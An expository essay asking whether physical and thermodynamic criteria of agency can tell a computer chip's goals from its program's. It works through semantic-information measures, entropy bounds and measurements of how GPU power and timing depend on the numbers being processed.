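# Thermodynamic criteria of agency applied to digital computers: the chip and the program

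## Why a computer is a hard case for physical definitions of agency

An agent is a system that acts by itself, toward some goal, in surroundings it can affect. People, dogs and bacteria are the usual examples, and a stone rolling downhill is the usual counterexample. Several theories from physics and theoretical biology try to make this distinction in physical terms. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it takes in energy and information and uses them to keep itself going. These theories were developed around living cells, and they fit digital computers badly. The chip takes in the energy, but any goals seem to belong to the program, and very little can be learned about those goals from the heat the chip gives off.

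### Agents and their observers

Agency has no settled definition. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), reviewed eight definitions from artificial intelligence, robotics and biology and drew three conditions from them. The system must be distinct from its environment, it must be a source of activity and not just be moved by outside forces, and some goal or norm must govern what it does. They also objected that most definitions rely on terms that need explaining just as much. A classic artificial intelligence textbook, for instance, defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving and acting, but doesn't specify who does the viewing.

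An observer with loose criteria can find agents everywhere. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill, or a broken thermostat, stuck on a single setting, with the goal of that setting. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a system's goal from its behaviour by looking for a reward that the behaviour would maximize. A reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot determine the goal. The observer has to add something, such as a preference for simple explanations. Abel and colleagues argue that the observer also has to choose where the system ends, what counts as its own action and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting.

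Some researchers accept this and build on it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (2018) formalises this idea by having a mechanical observer calculate its subjective probability that a system is an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the stance as optional and generally allows many different interpretations of one system as an agent. *Agency in Physics* (2020) goes further. It counts a person compressing a gas with a piston, or wind compressing air by driving it down a mountainside, as an agent as long as the physicist ignores the physics behind the push.

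Barandiaran and colleagues object that relying on an observer's judgement leads to a regress. If an agent needs an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, and the observer is also an agent, then the observer needs another observer, and so on. The regress matters little in practice, since an engineer can treat a chess program as an agent without first proving that she is one herself. But it is a problem for anyone who thinks that bacteria were already seeking food before there were any observers to regard them as agents.

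López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) worry instead, in *A Matter of Time*, that if any preferred state counts as a goal, then having goals does not distinguish a living cell from a thermostat. Yet a designer gave the thermostat its function, whereas the parts of a cell have theirs because they help keep the cell alive. A physical criterion is appealing because it might identify goals that belong to the system rather than to an observer.

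### Heat, work and entropy

Such a criterion takes most of its quantities from thermodynamics. Energy passes between bodies as work or as heat. Work is energy in an orderly form that could lift a weight, and heat is energy that spreads into the random motion of molecules. A hot cup of coffee and a cool room drift toward the same temperature until nothing more changes, a state called equilibrium. Before then, an engine could draw some work from the temperature difference. Free energy is the most work a system could yield in surroundings at a fixed temperature. Dissipation is the loss of free energy as heat, with no work done. A short circuit, for example, dissipates the free energy in a charged battery.

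Entropy has two definitions, and a computer forces one to keep them apart. The entropy of a body rises, when heat flows in slowly and reversibly, by the heat divided by the absolute temperature. Melting a gram of ice takes about 334 joules at 273 kelvin, so the entropy goes up by about 1.2 joules per kelvin. Shannon entropy, on the other hand, belongs to a probability distribution and measures uncertainty:

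S = −Σ p log p

Entropy is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

A microstate is one complete physical configuration of a system, down to the last molecule. For a body in equilibrium, thermodynamic entropy equals Boltzmann's constant k times the Shannon entropy, in nats, of the distribution over its microstates. One bit therefore corresponds to about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and a gram of ice gains over 10²³ bits when it melts. A graphics card with 100 gigabytes of memory stores 8 × 10¹¹ bits. Complete uncertainty about the contents of that memory is only as much entropy as about six trillionths of a gram of ice gains by melting.

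The second law of thermodynamics ties entropy to heat. In the form that Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, use for computers, it concerns the entropy production σ, the total entropy that a process adds to the system and its surroundings:

σ = ΔS + Σ Qᵢ / kTᵢ ≥ 0

Here ΔS is the change in the system's entropy, in nats, and Qᵢ is the heat that flows out of it into surroundings at temperature Tᵢ. A system can lower its entropy only by raising that of its surroundings by at least as much. If it is in a steady state, ΔS is zero, and any entropy it produces has to leave, usually as heat.

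### Staying out of equilibrium

Physics predicts how a cannonball will fall from the Tower of Pisa but is not much help with a pigeon, a comparison taken from Quanta Magazine's *How Life (and Death) Spring From Disorder* (2017). The pigeon breaks no physical law, but it pursues a goal. Whether physics can account for such behavior is an old question, and the modern discussion usually starts from a remark in the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's *What is Life?* (1944).

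Schrödinger asked what makes a piece of matter count as alive. A lifeless system in uniform surroundings soon runs down as friction stops its motion, temperatures even out, and reactive substances react. An organism keeps going for much longer, even though everything it does produces entropy and so pushes it toward equilibrium, which means death. He wrote that it stays alive by feeding on "negative entropy", meaning that it takes in well-ordered matter and returns it in a less ordered form.

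Physicist colleagues objected, and in a note to the chapter Schrödinger conceded that if he had been writing only for them, he would have discussed free energy instead. One of them, F. Simon, pointed out that the argument could not explain why people don't live on charcoal, since charcoal and the oxygen needed to burn it are also in a very orderly state. Schrödinger agreed, and added that giving off heat serves a purpose, because it carries away an organism's surplus entropy. The organism can therefore obey the second law while its own entropy hardly changes.

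Low entropy can't be enough for agency, since a diamond has low entropy and does nothing to keep it. Later writers therefore emphasize what a system does to maintain itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, describe autonomous agents as systems far from equilibrium that actively keep themselves in existence. Their own criterion is based on the information a system needs to continue existing. Their standard case is a bacterium that senses where food is and swims there, but they allow that robots could qualify. Theorists of biological autonomy such as Mossio require a loop: the system's organization makes its behaviour possible, and the behaviour helps to maintain that organization. On both accounts the goal is survival, and nobody has to assign it from outside.

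The Santa Fe workshop that Quanta Magazine covered ended without a consensus on how special biology is, and López-Díaz and Gershenson still find none on where self-organization or goal-directedness becomes agency. It was also hard to tell from energy alone what was acting, even before anyone considered computers. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of a gliding bird. The bird decides where it goes by tilting its wings now and then, but the wind supplies nearly all the energy, so judging by energy alone would mean attributing the flight to the wind.

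### What a chip does when it runs a language model

In a computer the gap between energy and control is wider still. Take a language model, a program that continues a text. It works in a loop:

1. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each.
2. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer it mixes information between the tokens and multiplies the lists by large tables of fixed numbers, called weights, which earlier training has set.
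3. After the last layer it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities.
4. It picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and starts again.

Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so they suit a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with thousands of small arithmetic circuits that work in parallel. The GPU fetches weights from the memory next to it, sends them through these circuits and writes the results back. Each circuit is made of logic gates, which combine bits by simple rules, and each gate is made of a few transistors, which are electrical switches. A wire near the supply voltage stands for 1 and a wire near zero volts stands for 0. A clock signal keeps the circuits in step, more than a billion times a second. Whenever a wire changes its value, charge flows onto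 or off it, and this dissipates energy as heat.

A chip in this condition is far from equilibrium, and Wolpert and colleagues stress that this is true of computers generally. In that one respect, the chip resembles an organism.

A running computer can be described at two levels. The hardware level gives the machine's physical states, such as charges, currents and temperatures. The computational level gives the states and steps of the program it runs, such as tokens, weights and scores. A great many microstates, or exact physical states, correspond to one state of the program, because a wire at 0.70 volts and a wire at 0.72 volts both count as 1, however the electrons inside them are arranged. A logical state is a set of microstates that the machine treats as the same pattern of bits.

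The program can stay the same while the hardware changes, and the hardware can stay the same while the program changes. The same language model can run on chips of quite different design, and in principle on paper, with hardly anything physical in common between the runs. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. One GPU can also run a language model in the morning and a weather forecast in the afternoon, giving off heat in both cases. Still, a running program does not exist apart from the hardware. The computer scientist Russ Abbott observes in *Emergence Explained* that one can define a computation without mentioning any machine, but it takes place only while electrons are flowing.

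### Two heater programs

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a chip controls an electric heater in a room. Many times a minute, its program reads a thermometer and sets a bit b to 1 if the temperature is below 20 °C and to 0 otherwise. It then sends b to the heater, where 1 means on and 0 means off. Now suppose a second program is identical except that it sends 1 − b.

Suppose it is 5 °C outdoors and the heater, if left on permanently, would hold the room at 30 °C. Under the original program, the room settles close to 20 °C whatever temperature it starts at. Under the inverted program, a room at 19 °C gets no heat and cools to 5 °C, while a room at 21 °C is heated continuously and warms to 30 °C. The programs have opposite purposes, in the limited sense that a heater control has a purpose, because the original moves the room toward 20 °C and the inverted one moves it away.

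The two programs are almost indistinguishable inside the chip. Given the same thermometer readings, they carry out the same instructions at the same ticks of the clock. The inversion doesn't need an extra step, because the programmer can just swap two stored constants. When the original's output goes from 0 to 1, the copy's goes from 1 to 0, so the output wires switch equally often. The least heat that a computation must release depends on the information it loses, and the inversion loses none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* gives NOT as an example of a logically reversible operation, because anyone who sees its output can work out its input.

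The physical difference is plain in the room, where one heater is on and the other is off. But the heater and the room lie outside the chip, and someone who looks there to find out what the program is for is again inferring a goal from behaviour. The trick also works with large programs. A language model whose final yes or no opens a valve does the same billions of multiplications whichever way round the last bit is.

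In a similar example from biology, Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a mutant bacterium that detects food as well as any other but swims away from it. Its machinery could be nearly identical to that of a normal bacterium, but the mutant starves, so a criterion based on survival separates the two. The same criterion can't separate the two heater programs, because both chips stay far from equilibrium for as long as they have mains power, whether the room is comfortable or freezing.

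If a physical theory of agency is to cover computers, do its criteria have to refer to the states of programs, where the two heater controls plainly differ, instead of the states of chips? If so, are those criteria still thermodynamic in any sense?

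## What the physical criteria say about a chip

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's criterion has the most fully developed mathematics of the physical criteria for agency. They meant it to apply to any physical system, living or not, so it should give some answer for a graphics card. The answer depends on several choices the analyst has to make first, and these matter a good deal for a chip.

### Information that a system needs

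Information theory measures how strongly two things are correlated, but not what the correlation means. People often account for meaning by assuming a goal. For example, tomorrow's share prices matter to a trader because she wants to make money. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that this goal comes from whoever is doing the analysis. Some philosophers of biology take the goal from natural selection instead. On this view, a small black spot in a frog's visual field stands for a fly because snapping at such spots fed the frog's ancestors. This can't work for things that didn't evolve, such as chips. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that information is semantic, or meaningful to a system, if the system needs it to go on existing.

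To turn this into a calculation, they divide the world into a system X and an environment Y and choose a period τ over which to follow them. They also need a probability distribution over the starting states, since the method compares whole populations, such as many birds in many forests. A viability function then gives a number for how far the system still exists at the end. They mostly use the negative Shannon entropy of the system's state at time τ:

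V = −S(X_τ) = Σ p(x) log p(x)

The thought behind this is that there are far more ways of being dead than of being alive. According to one estimate they cite, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of 2 to the power of 46 million. Let |X| be the number of states a system could be in and |A| the number in which it can still maintain itself. The probability of finding it in one of those viable states is then, approximately,

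p(A) ≤ (log|X| − S) / (log|X| − log|A|)

For the bacterium, the denominator is 46 million bits. If the uncertainty about its atoms were a million bits below the maximum, its chance of being alive would be about 2% at best. Low entropy is therefore necessary for survival but not sufficient. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also concede that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so the measure would not detect a change from one into the other.

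The information that the system has about its environment at the start is their mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = S(X) + S(Y) − S(X,Y)

To find out whether the system needs this information, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble it. They keep the same population of systems and the same population of environments but pair them at random. Then they let everything run for the period τ and compare the result with what happens without scrambling. The difference is the value of information:

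ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Rocks crumble so slowly that swapping them between fields barely changes how many have turned to dust a year later, so the value of information for them is close to zero. A hurricane scores about as low, even though a flow of free energy from the warm ocean to the cold atmosphere keeps it far from equilibrium, because moving it to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air barely affects its condition an hour later. Birds that hide food and remember where they put it score much higher. If they are moved to a random forest, they can't find their stores, and more of them die within the year.

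A large ΔV shows that some of the information matters, but not which part. Suppose an animal knows which of two places has food, and also has 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. Only 1 of its 1,001 bits is semantic. To isolate that bit, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble part of the information at a time. Each partial scramble uses a coarse-graining, which groups some states of the environment together so that the system can no longer distinguish them. They look for the coarse-graining that leaves the least mutual information without changing viability. The information that remains is the amount of semantic information, and its share of the original total is the semantic efficiency.

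All of this concerns *stored* semantic information, which the system has at the start. A bacterium swimming toward food picks up information as it goes, and for this they define *observed* semantic information. Here they leave the starting states alone and scramble the transfer entropy:

I(Y_t ; X_t+1 | X_t)

This measures how much the environment's present state reduces uncertainty about the system's next state when the system's present state is already known. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied this version to a simulated forager that detects units of a resource with a sensor. The paper replaced negative entropy with the forager's expected lifetime, which is easier to interpret.

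Semantic information can be worth far more than it costs. Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules of free energy is in one of two places and there is only time to reach one of them. Finding out which takes at least kT ln 2 of work, a minute amount at room temperature. An animal that doesn't find out misses the hamburger half the time and loses half a million joules on average, enough to lower its entropy by over 10²⁶ bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the ratio of benefit to cost the thermodynamic multiplier:

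κ = ΔV / I(X;Y)

A value above 1 means that the information is worth more than the minimum work needed to acquire it. The actual work may be greater, and something other than the system may have done it.

### Seeking food and avoiding it

Kolchinsky and Wolpert worked out these quantities for a simple simulated agent. The agent starts in the middle of a row of five places. Food lies in one of the five at random, and the agent has exact information about which. At each step it moves toward the food, and it eats if it gets within one place of the food. If it goes five steps without eating, it dies, which adds 100 bits to its entropy.

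The agent starts with log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information, but only 1.37 of them are semantic. When the food is in one of the three middle places, the agent can eat without moving, so it doesn't matter which of the three it is. Scrambling all of the information lowers viability by 22.1 bits after five steps, roughly what one would expect if one more agent in every five starved. The multiplier, which is the viability lost per bit of information scrambled, is therefore 9.5.

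In a second version, the agent moves away from where it believes the food is. The information now harms the agent, and its value is −13.7 bits. The amount of semantic information is still 1.37 bits, because it depends only on how many bits affect the agent's survival, whether they help or harm it.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more semantic information a physical system has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent, but they leave open whether to measure the amount of that information or its value. The agent that starves itself is as much an agent as the one that eats if we measure the amount, and only the value distinguishes them. They also let the scientist choose the system's boundary, the period and the starting distribution. Alternatively, they suggest searching for the choices that maximize semantic information, which might identify the agents in a physical system automatically.

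### A graphics card as the system

In this illustration, the system is a graphics card running a language model, and the period is a year. The environment is everything else, including the power supply, the air that cools the card, the people who use it and the world they ask about. The illustration is not a result of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's, and its numbers are rough.

Measured by negative entropy, a card oddly exists less fully when it is working than when it is switched off, because running warms it. Warming a gram of silicon from 30 °C to 80 °C raises its entropy by about 0.11 joules per kelvin, or 10²² bits. That is more than ten billion times the entropy of a 100-gigabyte memory with completely unknown contents, so any change the language model makes to the uncertainty about its memory is far too small to notice. A card that stops working because a solder joint cracks also has nearly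 the same entropy as before, and does not fall apart as a dead bacterium does.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss other viability functions. One is the system's distance from thermodynamic equilibrium, but an open system generally has no equilibrium distribution from which to measure that distance. Their example is a layer of fluid between a hot plate and a cold one, and the same problem arises for a card between a power supply and a stream of cool air. Another viability function is the probability that the system is in a viable state. Those states are extremely hard to specify for a bacterium but easy for a card, because one can run the manufacturer's tests to see whether it works.

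Suppose 10,000 cards in different cities all run the same language model for local users. Each card's memory holds its users' questions and documents, so it has plenty of information about its surroundings. Now suppose someone shuffles the memory contents among the cards, so that the card in Oslo gets those of the card in Lima. Users will get answers based on other people's questions and documents, but a year later about as many cards will have failed as without the swap, because the solder and fans wear out at much the same rate whatever the text is about. The value of information is therefore close to zero, as it was for the rock.

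The model's weights need a separate test. Mutual information requires variation, and every card has the same weights, so in this population the weights have no mutual information with the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The test would require imagining a population of worlds with different facts, each with a model trained on its own text, and then swapping the weights between worlds. The models would get their capitals wrong, but the cards would keep multiplying.

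The value of the information can only be said to be close to zero, because different numbers switch different wires, and swapping one for another may slightly change how warm a card gets and therefore how long it lasts. This effect is negligible when measuring the value of information, but it can inflate the amount. Viability has to stay exactly the same, so any bit with even a slight effect on the card's lifetime counts in full. Sowinski and colleagues found something similar in their forager. The curve relating information to lifetime had a threshold, but each bit affected the forager's persistence on both sides of it. If amount is the criterion, a language model could seem rich in semantic information for reasons that have nothing to do with language.

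A running card needs a constant supply of free energy, like the hurricane and unlike the rock. But the hurricane dissipates without its supply, whereas a card can be unplugged for a year and still work afterwards. If the language model gives wrong answers about tax law, the card's owner is more likely to reload the software than to throw the card away. The result would be different if the model ran the building's cooling system, because a wrong belief about the weather could then overheat and damage the card.

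### The temperature sensor

Some information in the card is relevant to its survival. Graphics processors contain temperature sensors, and when a chip gets too hot, a control circuit throttles it by lowering the clock speed, so the wires switch less often and give off less heat.

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 cards have a broken fan, and that an overheating chip burns out unless it slows down. (Real cards usually have further protection, such as switching themselves off.) With accurate sensors, every card survives. If the sensor readings are swapped at random, then on average 99 of the 100 cards with a broken fan get a reading from a cool card, run at full speed and burn out. The probability of survival falls from 100% to about 99%. Since fans rarely break, each sensor carries only about 0.08 bits of information about whether its own fan is working. Those 0.08 bits raise the probability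 of survival by about a percentage point, while megabytes of text about Oslo have almost no effect on it.

One might take this as a refutation, since throttling must be among the least agent-like things that happen in a computer running a language model. Kolchinsky and Wolpert could reply that the ranking is correct, because they ask what information means to the system itself, and text about Oslo means nothing to silicon, even though it means something to people in Oslo. On this reading, the chip isn't much of an agent, which is unsurprising. The reply defends the criterion well, but it doesn't help determine whether the *program* is an agent.

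The sensor's score also depends on where one draws the boundary. If the fan belongs to the environment, the reading provides observed semantic information. If the system includes both the card and the fan, the reading is information that one part of the system has about another. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention this internal kind as a possible extension, suited to processes like regulating body temperature. They also mention information that the environment has about the system. An artificial pancreas, as part of a person's environment, keeps the person alive by measuring their blood glucose and delivering insulin. A data centre does the same for its chips by monitoring them and turning up the cooling.

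Of the two heater programs, one holds the room at 20 °C and the other, the inverted program, drives it away from 20 °C. If the chip sits in a cupboard in another room, its survival is the same under either program, and scrambling the thermometer readings does it no harm. If the chip sits in the heated room and viability is again measured by negative entropy, the programs give different results, but only because the measure tracks the chip's temperature. When the room starts just below 20 °C, the inverted program lets it cool, and a colder chip has lower entropy, so the inverted program leaves the chip more viable. When the room starts just above 20 °C, the program that holds the temperature steady leaves the chip more viable.

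One could run such a test on real hardware with many chips, a way to swap information between them and a count of the survivors. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say in a footnote that much of their approach works for any dynamical system, physical or not. That would allow a viability function over the states of a program.

### The entropy cost of choosing

Carlo Rovelli's *Agency in Physics* starts from choice instead of survival. An agent that picks one of N alternatives generates log₂ N bits of information, in the sense that an observer who couldn't predict the outcome can see it afterwards. Choosing is irreversible because the alternatives share a past and differ only in their futures. Rovelli infers that entropy must increase when an agent chooses, and that this increase makes the information possible.

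He shows how with a very simple model. The agent is a hot body at temperature T_a, and the world is a set of N colder bodies at temperature T_w. Every so often the agent touches one of the N at random and passes it some heat. For a while that body is warmer than the others, which leaves a record of the "choice", and then the cold bodies even out before the next contact. Let C be the agent's heat capacity, t the average time between contacts and t_a the much longer time over which the agent cools. Each contact transfers heat Q = C T_a t / t_a and raises the total entropy by about Q/T_w − Q/T_a. The information can't exceed this increase, so

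N < 2^[ (t / t_a) × C (T_a − T_w) / T_w ]

with C in units of Boltzmann's constant. If the two temperatures are equal, the right-hand side is 1 and there is nothing to choose between.

A graphics processor meets this criterion easily, and would do so just as easily if it printed the same word forever. Suppose a chip at 80 °C gives off 700 watts into air at 27 °C while running a language model that produces 100 tokens a second. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 generates at most 17 bits. The chip gives off 7 joules of heat per token, and the flow of that heat from the chip to the air alone raises the entropy by about 4 × 10²⁰ bits.

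Applying the bound requires measuring the heat and the temperatures and counting the alternatives. The bound can't distinguish between the heater programs, because each has two possible outputs and so generates at most one bit, regardless of which output goes with which reading. The model sets a low standard for agency, since a hot stone that bumps into cold ones at random would meet it.

Rovelli calls a computer that controls a door an internal agent, meaning that an observer could reconstruct the dynamics that govern it. A person deciding whether to open the door is an independent agent, too complex to reconstruct. The chip is an internal agent under either heater program. A language model might be an independent agent for its users and an internal one for an engineer who can replay the calculation, so this distinction again depends on the observer.

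### Memory that doesn't help to predict

A bacterium, a thermostat and a chip all retain traces of past conditions, and some of those traces are no guide to the future. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *Thermodynamics of Prediction*, proved that this useless memory has a price in energy. They consider a system in surroundings at temperature T and a changing signal that acts on it. At each step the signal jumps from x_t to x_t+1 while the system's state s_t stays put, and then the system relaxes. The work dissipated in the jump is, on average,

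W = kT [ I(s_t ; x_t) − I(s_t ; x_t+1) ]

with information in nats. The first term is the information that the system's state holds about the current signal, and the second is the information it holds about the next one. The formula follows from bookkeeping. During the jump the system's energy rises by exactly the work done on it. But the state took shape under the old signal, so the new signal is usually a worse guide to it, and the uncertainty about the state goes up. That extra uncertainty is entropy, and it reduces the free energy one could get back. They concluded that any device that keeps a memory of its surroundings and wastes as little energy as possible has to be predictive. Prediction is also central to the free energy principle, but there "free energy" is a statistical quantity that need not come in joules, whereas this result is about ordinary work and heat.

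Applying this criterion requires measuring the joint statistics of the device's state and the signal at successive moments. If both heater-control chips receive the same recording of temperatures, the result is the same for each, because b and 1 − b carry equal information about any reading. In a real room the results could differ, because the heater affects later readings. Under the original program the temperature hovers around 20 °C, where a reading just below the mark is an unreliable guide to the next. Under the inverted program a room that starts cold stays cold, and a single bit predicts every later reading, so the inverted program would have the less wasteful memory. This applies the result beyond its original setting, in which the system doesn't influence the signal. The difference would be at most kT ln 2 per reading, which is negligible compared with the heat an ordinary chip gives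 off.

### Dissipation that maintains itself

Aguilera and Barandiaran's *Thermina* (2024) is closer in spirit to Kolchinsky and Wolpert's work. It is a minimal model of an autonomous agent in stochastic thermodynamics, the branch of physics that deals with heat and work in small, fluctuating systems. Hamidi and Deacon's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2026) describes the agent as maintaining itself through a loop in which its dissipation helps to preserve the conditions for further dissipation. Sustained entropy production is the signature of this self-maintaining state.

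Hamidi and Deacon object that the model assumes the loop. An external "charger" supplies the energy, and the model's geometry guarantees that the dissipation is productive. They prefer a hypothetical virus-like particle they call an autogen. In it, one chemical process makes catalysts and another assembles a container around them, and each process creates the conditions the other needs. They contrast this with a candle flame, which also dissipates energy in an orderly way but only uses up its fuel.

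Entropy production is easy to measure. A graphics processor running at 700 watts in a room at 27 °C produces over 2 × 10²³ bits of entropy a second. A two-kilowatt room heater produces almost three times as much, so entropy production can't be enough by itself to show agency. One would also have to show that the dissipation helps maintain the system that produces it, and in a graphics processor it doesn't. The chip literally has an external charger, and the heat it gives off wears it out, so it needs a fan.

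The two heater programs produce entropy at practically the same rate inside the chip. The rates differ if the heater is included, because holding the room at 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside takes a heater that is on 60% of the time, whereas the inverted program ends up leaving the heater either always on or always off. But a heater on a timer, running for 36 minutes in every hour with no thermometer, would produce entropy at the same average rate as the thermostat and would keep the room near 20 °C until the weather changed.

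## How a chip makes heat, and how much depends on the data

A chip gives off nearly the same heat running either heater program because swapping one bit changes so little inside it. The difference may be greater for larger programs. A language model that has learned one goal can differ in billions of weights from a model that has learned the opposite goal, and a chip can draw quite different amounts of power depending on the numbers it processes.

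### From supply voltage to heat

Each wire on a chip acts as a small capacitor, taking up charge as its voltage rises. To switch a wire of capacitance C from 0 to 1, a supply at voltage V pushes a charge CV onto it and does work CV². Half of that energy is stored on the wire, and the other half heats the transistor that the current flows through. When the wire goes back to 0, its charge drains through another transistor, and the stored half turns into heat as well. A full cycle therefore turns CV² of electrical energy into heat, however well the transistors conduct.

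For a whole chip, one adds up the wires and multiplies by how often they switch. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, give the standard equation for the power P:

P = α C V² f + P_stat

Here C is the total capacitance of the chip's logic, f is the clock frequency, and α is the activity factor, the fraction of the capacitance that switches in a given tick. P_stat is static power, which the chip draws even when nothing switches. If a chip runs at 0.8 volts and 1.5 gigahertz and its switching power is 400 watts, αC is about 0.4 microfarads, equivalent to about 400 million wires of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads) each charging at every tick.

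Switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10% cuts switching power by 19%. Lowering the clock frequency by 10% cuts switching power by 10%, but the job takes proportionally longer, so its total switching energy stays the same. The switching energy per operation depends on the voltage, the activity factor and the capacitance involved in each operation, but not on the clock frequency.

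Static power is mostly leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. These currents add up because a large chip has tens of billions of transistors. An idle card also uses power to keep its clock running, refresh its memory and turn its fans.

Moving data takes energy too, because a long wire has more capacitance than a short one. Kimpson and colleagues cite figures for an older manufacturing process, in which arithmetic and on-chip memory access took from 0.03 to 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending on the number format and where the data were. *FinGraV* (2024), a study of how GPU power varies over very short times, found the highest memory power in the multiplication that put the most strain on the caches, the small stores of data close to the arithmetic circuits. Generating text with a language model involves a lot of memory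 traffic, because the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token, although one fetch can serve several users if the chip answers them together.

Fairly simple equipment can show that a chip draws different amounts of power for different operations. Magoulès, Cheik Ahamed and colleagues (2014), in *Power Consumption Analysis of Parallel Algorithms on GPUs*, used current clamps to measure the power going into an older graphics card. An oscilloscope showed separate levels for allocating memory, copying data, adding, multiplying and standing by.

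### Where the electricity goes

Almost all the electrical energy that enters a chip leaves as heat, whatever the chip computes. Energy is conserved, so in steady operation it must leave as fast as it arrives. The chip does no mechanical work, and the signals it sends along cables carry very little energy, which turns to heat in the circuits at the other end.

The memory can't hold much energy either. Suppose each bit of a 100-gigabyte memory is stored on a ten-femtofarad capacitor at one volt, and every bit is 1. The memory then stores about four millijoules, which a 700-watt card uses in six microseconds. A correct proof takes no more energy to store than meaningless text of the same length. Erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit, but this is far smaller than any of these amounts.

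So the *share* of the electricity that becomes heat hardly depends on the data. The *amount* of electricity does, because it depends on α, which depends on the numbers that go through the circuits. A multiplier's input wires stay as they are if it receives the same two numbers at every tick, but about half of them change each time if it receives new random bits.

### The same multiplication with different numbers

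Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, measured how large this effect can be. They used an A100, an Nvidia graphics processor for data centres, to multiply pairs of 16,384 × 16,384 matrices (tables of numbers). In one case, every entry in the first matrix was 2.0 and every entry in the second was 0.5. In the other, the entries were random numbers between 0 and 1. The chip drew about 239 watts with the fixed values. With the random values, it drew about 398 watts, which is 67% more, and ran about 4% slower.

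Matrices that were half zeros and half random numbers drew as much power as fully random ones, provided the two alternated finely enough. Even a fine checkerboard of zeros and a single repeated value drew close to the chip's full rated power. Power depended less on the values themselves than on how much they changed from one row or column to the next, as expected if the extra power comes from switching.

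The effect was much smaller on an ordinary AMD processor, which drew 19% more power with random values. The tests also covered only one operation, on artificial matrices, in a 64-bit number format that language models rarely use.

In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024) tested conditions closer to those of machine learning. They multiplied smaller matrices, with 2,048 rows and columns, on another version of the A100. They used four set-ups: 32-bit numbers, 16-bit numbers, 8-bit integers, and 16-bit numbers on tensor cores, circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. The last set-up, the usual choice for AI, drew the most power.

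Within each set-up, Gregersen and colleagues varied the numbers' values, how similar their bits were, their order and how many were zero. These changes altered the power used by up to 38%, while the time per multiplication stayed the same to within microseconds. Sorting the numbers or replacing some with zeros could reduce power use, but adding zeros to already sorted matrices could increase it. Some of the tests gave similar trends on Nvidia's H100 and V100, and weaker ones on an older card. Gregersen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the number of bits that flip, but the correlation they found was not entirely consistent, and they had not yet tested the explanation directly.

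The numbers can also affect how long a multiplication takes. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found this by accident while comparing two ways of moving data between chips for *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*. One way seemed to make the multiplications faster, until they noticed that one test had used ordinary random weights and the other whatever was already in memory. They then timed dense multiplications, which handle one large pair of matrices, and grouped ones, which handle several pairs together. They ran both on a single Nvidia B300 and changed only the weights.

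| Weights | Grouped multiplication | Dense multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Random, normally distributed | 31.1 ms | 24.7 ms |
| Random signs, one magnitude | 26.0 ms | 24.2 ms |
| One constant value | 20.6 ms | 24.4 ms |
| All zeros | 18.9 ms | 19.4 ms |

Zeros cut the time by 39% in the grouped multiplication and 21% in the dense one. A constant value made the grouped multiplication much faster but barely affected the dense one, so making the weights less random does not reliably speed up the multiplication.

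One possible explanation is that random numbers switch more wires and push the chip to its power limit, so it lowers its clock frequency. *FinGraV* found that heavy matrix multiplications make a card's firmware lower the clock. Tao and colleagues saw B300s slow down at their power limit in a separate test, but they had varied the shape of the matrices, not the numbers in them. Their timing test was a single run with five timed repetitions. They didn't record power or clock frequency during it, and they leave the cause open.

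Most of these comparisons set random numbers against zeros, constants or neatly ordered values. The weights of a trained model look much more like random numbers, and different kinds of random numbers gave similar results. When Tao and colleagues replaced normally distributed weights with uniformly distributed ones, the times rose by only 2% and 4%. Two trained models of the same design would therefore probably differ by far less than the 67% from the A100, although some difference is quite possible.

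### Joules per token and per answer

*TokenJoule* (2026) describes a method for predicting a language model's energy use from published hardware constants, without looking at the content of the text. In 127 runs on single A100s, with models of 1 to 13 billion weights and varying lengths and amounts of text, the predictions were off by an average of 3.4% for running the models and 4.4% for training them. The runs were not designed to vary the meaning of the text, but errors this small suggest that content does not have a large effect on energy use.

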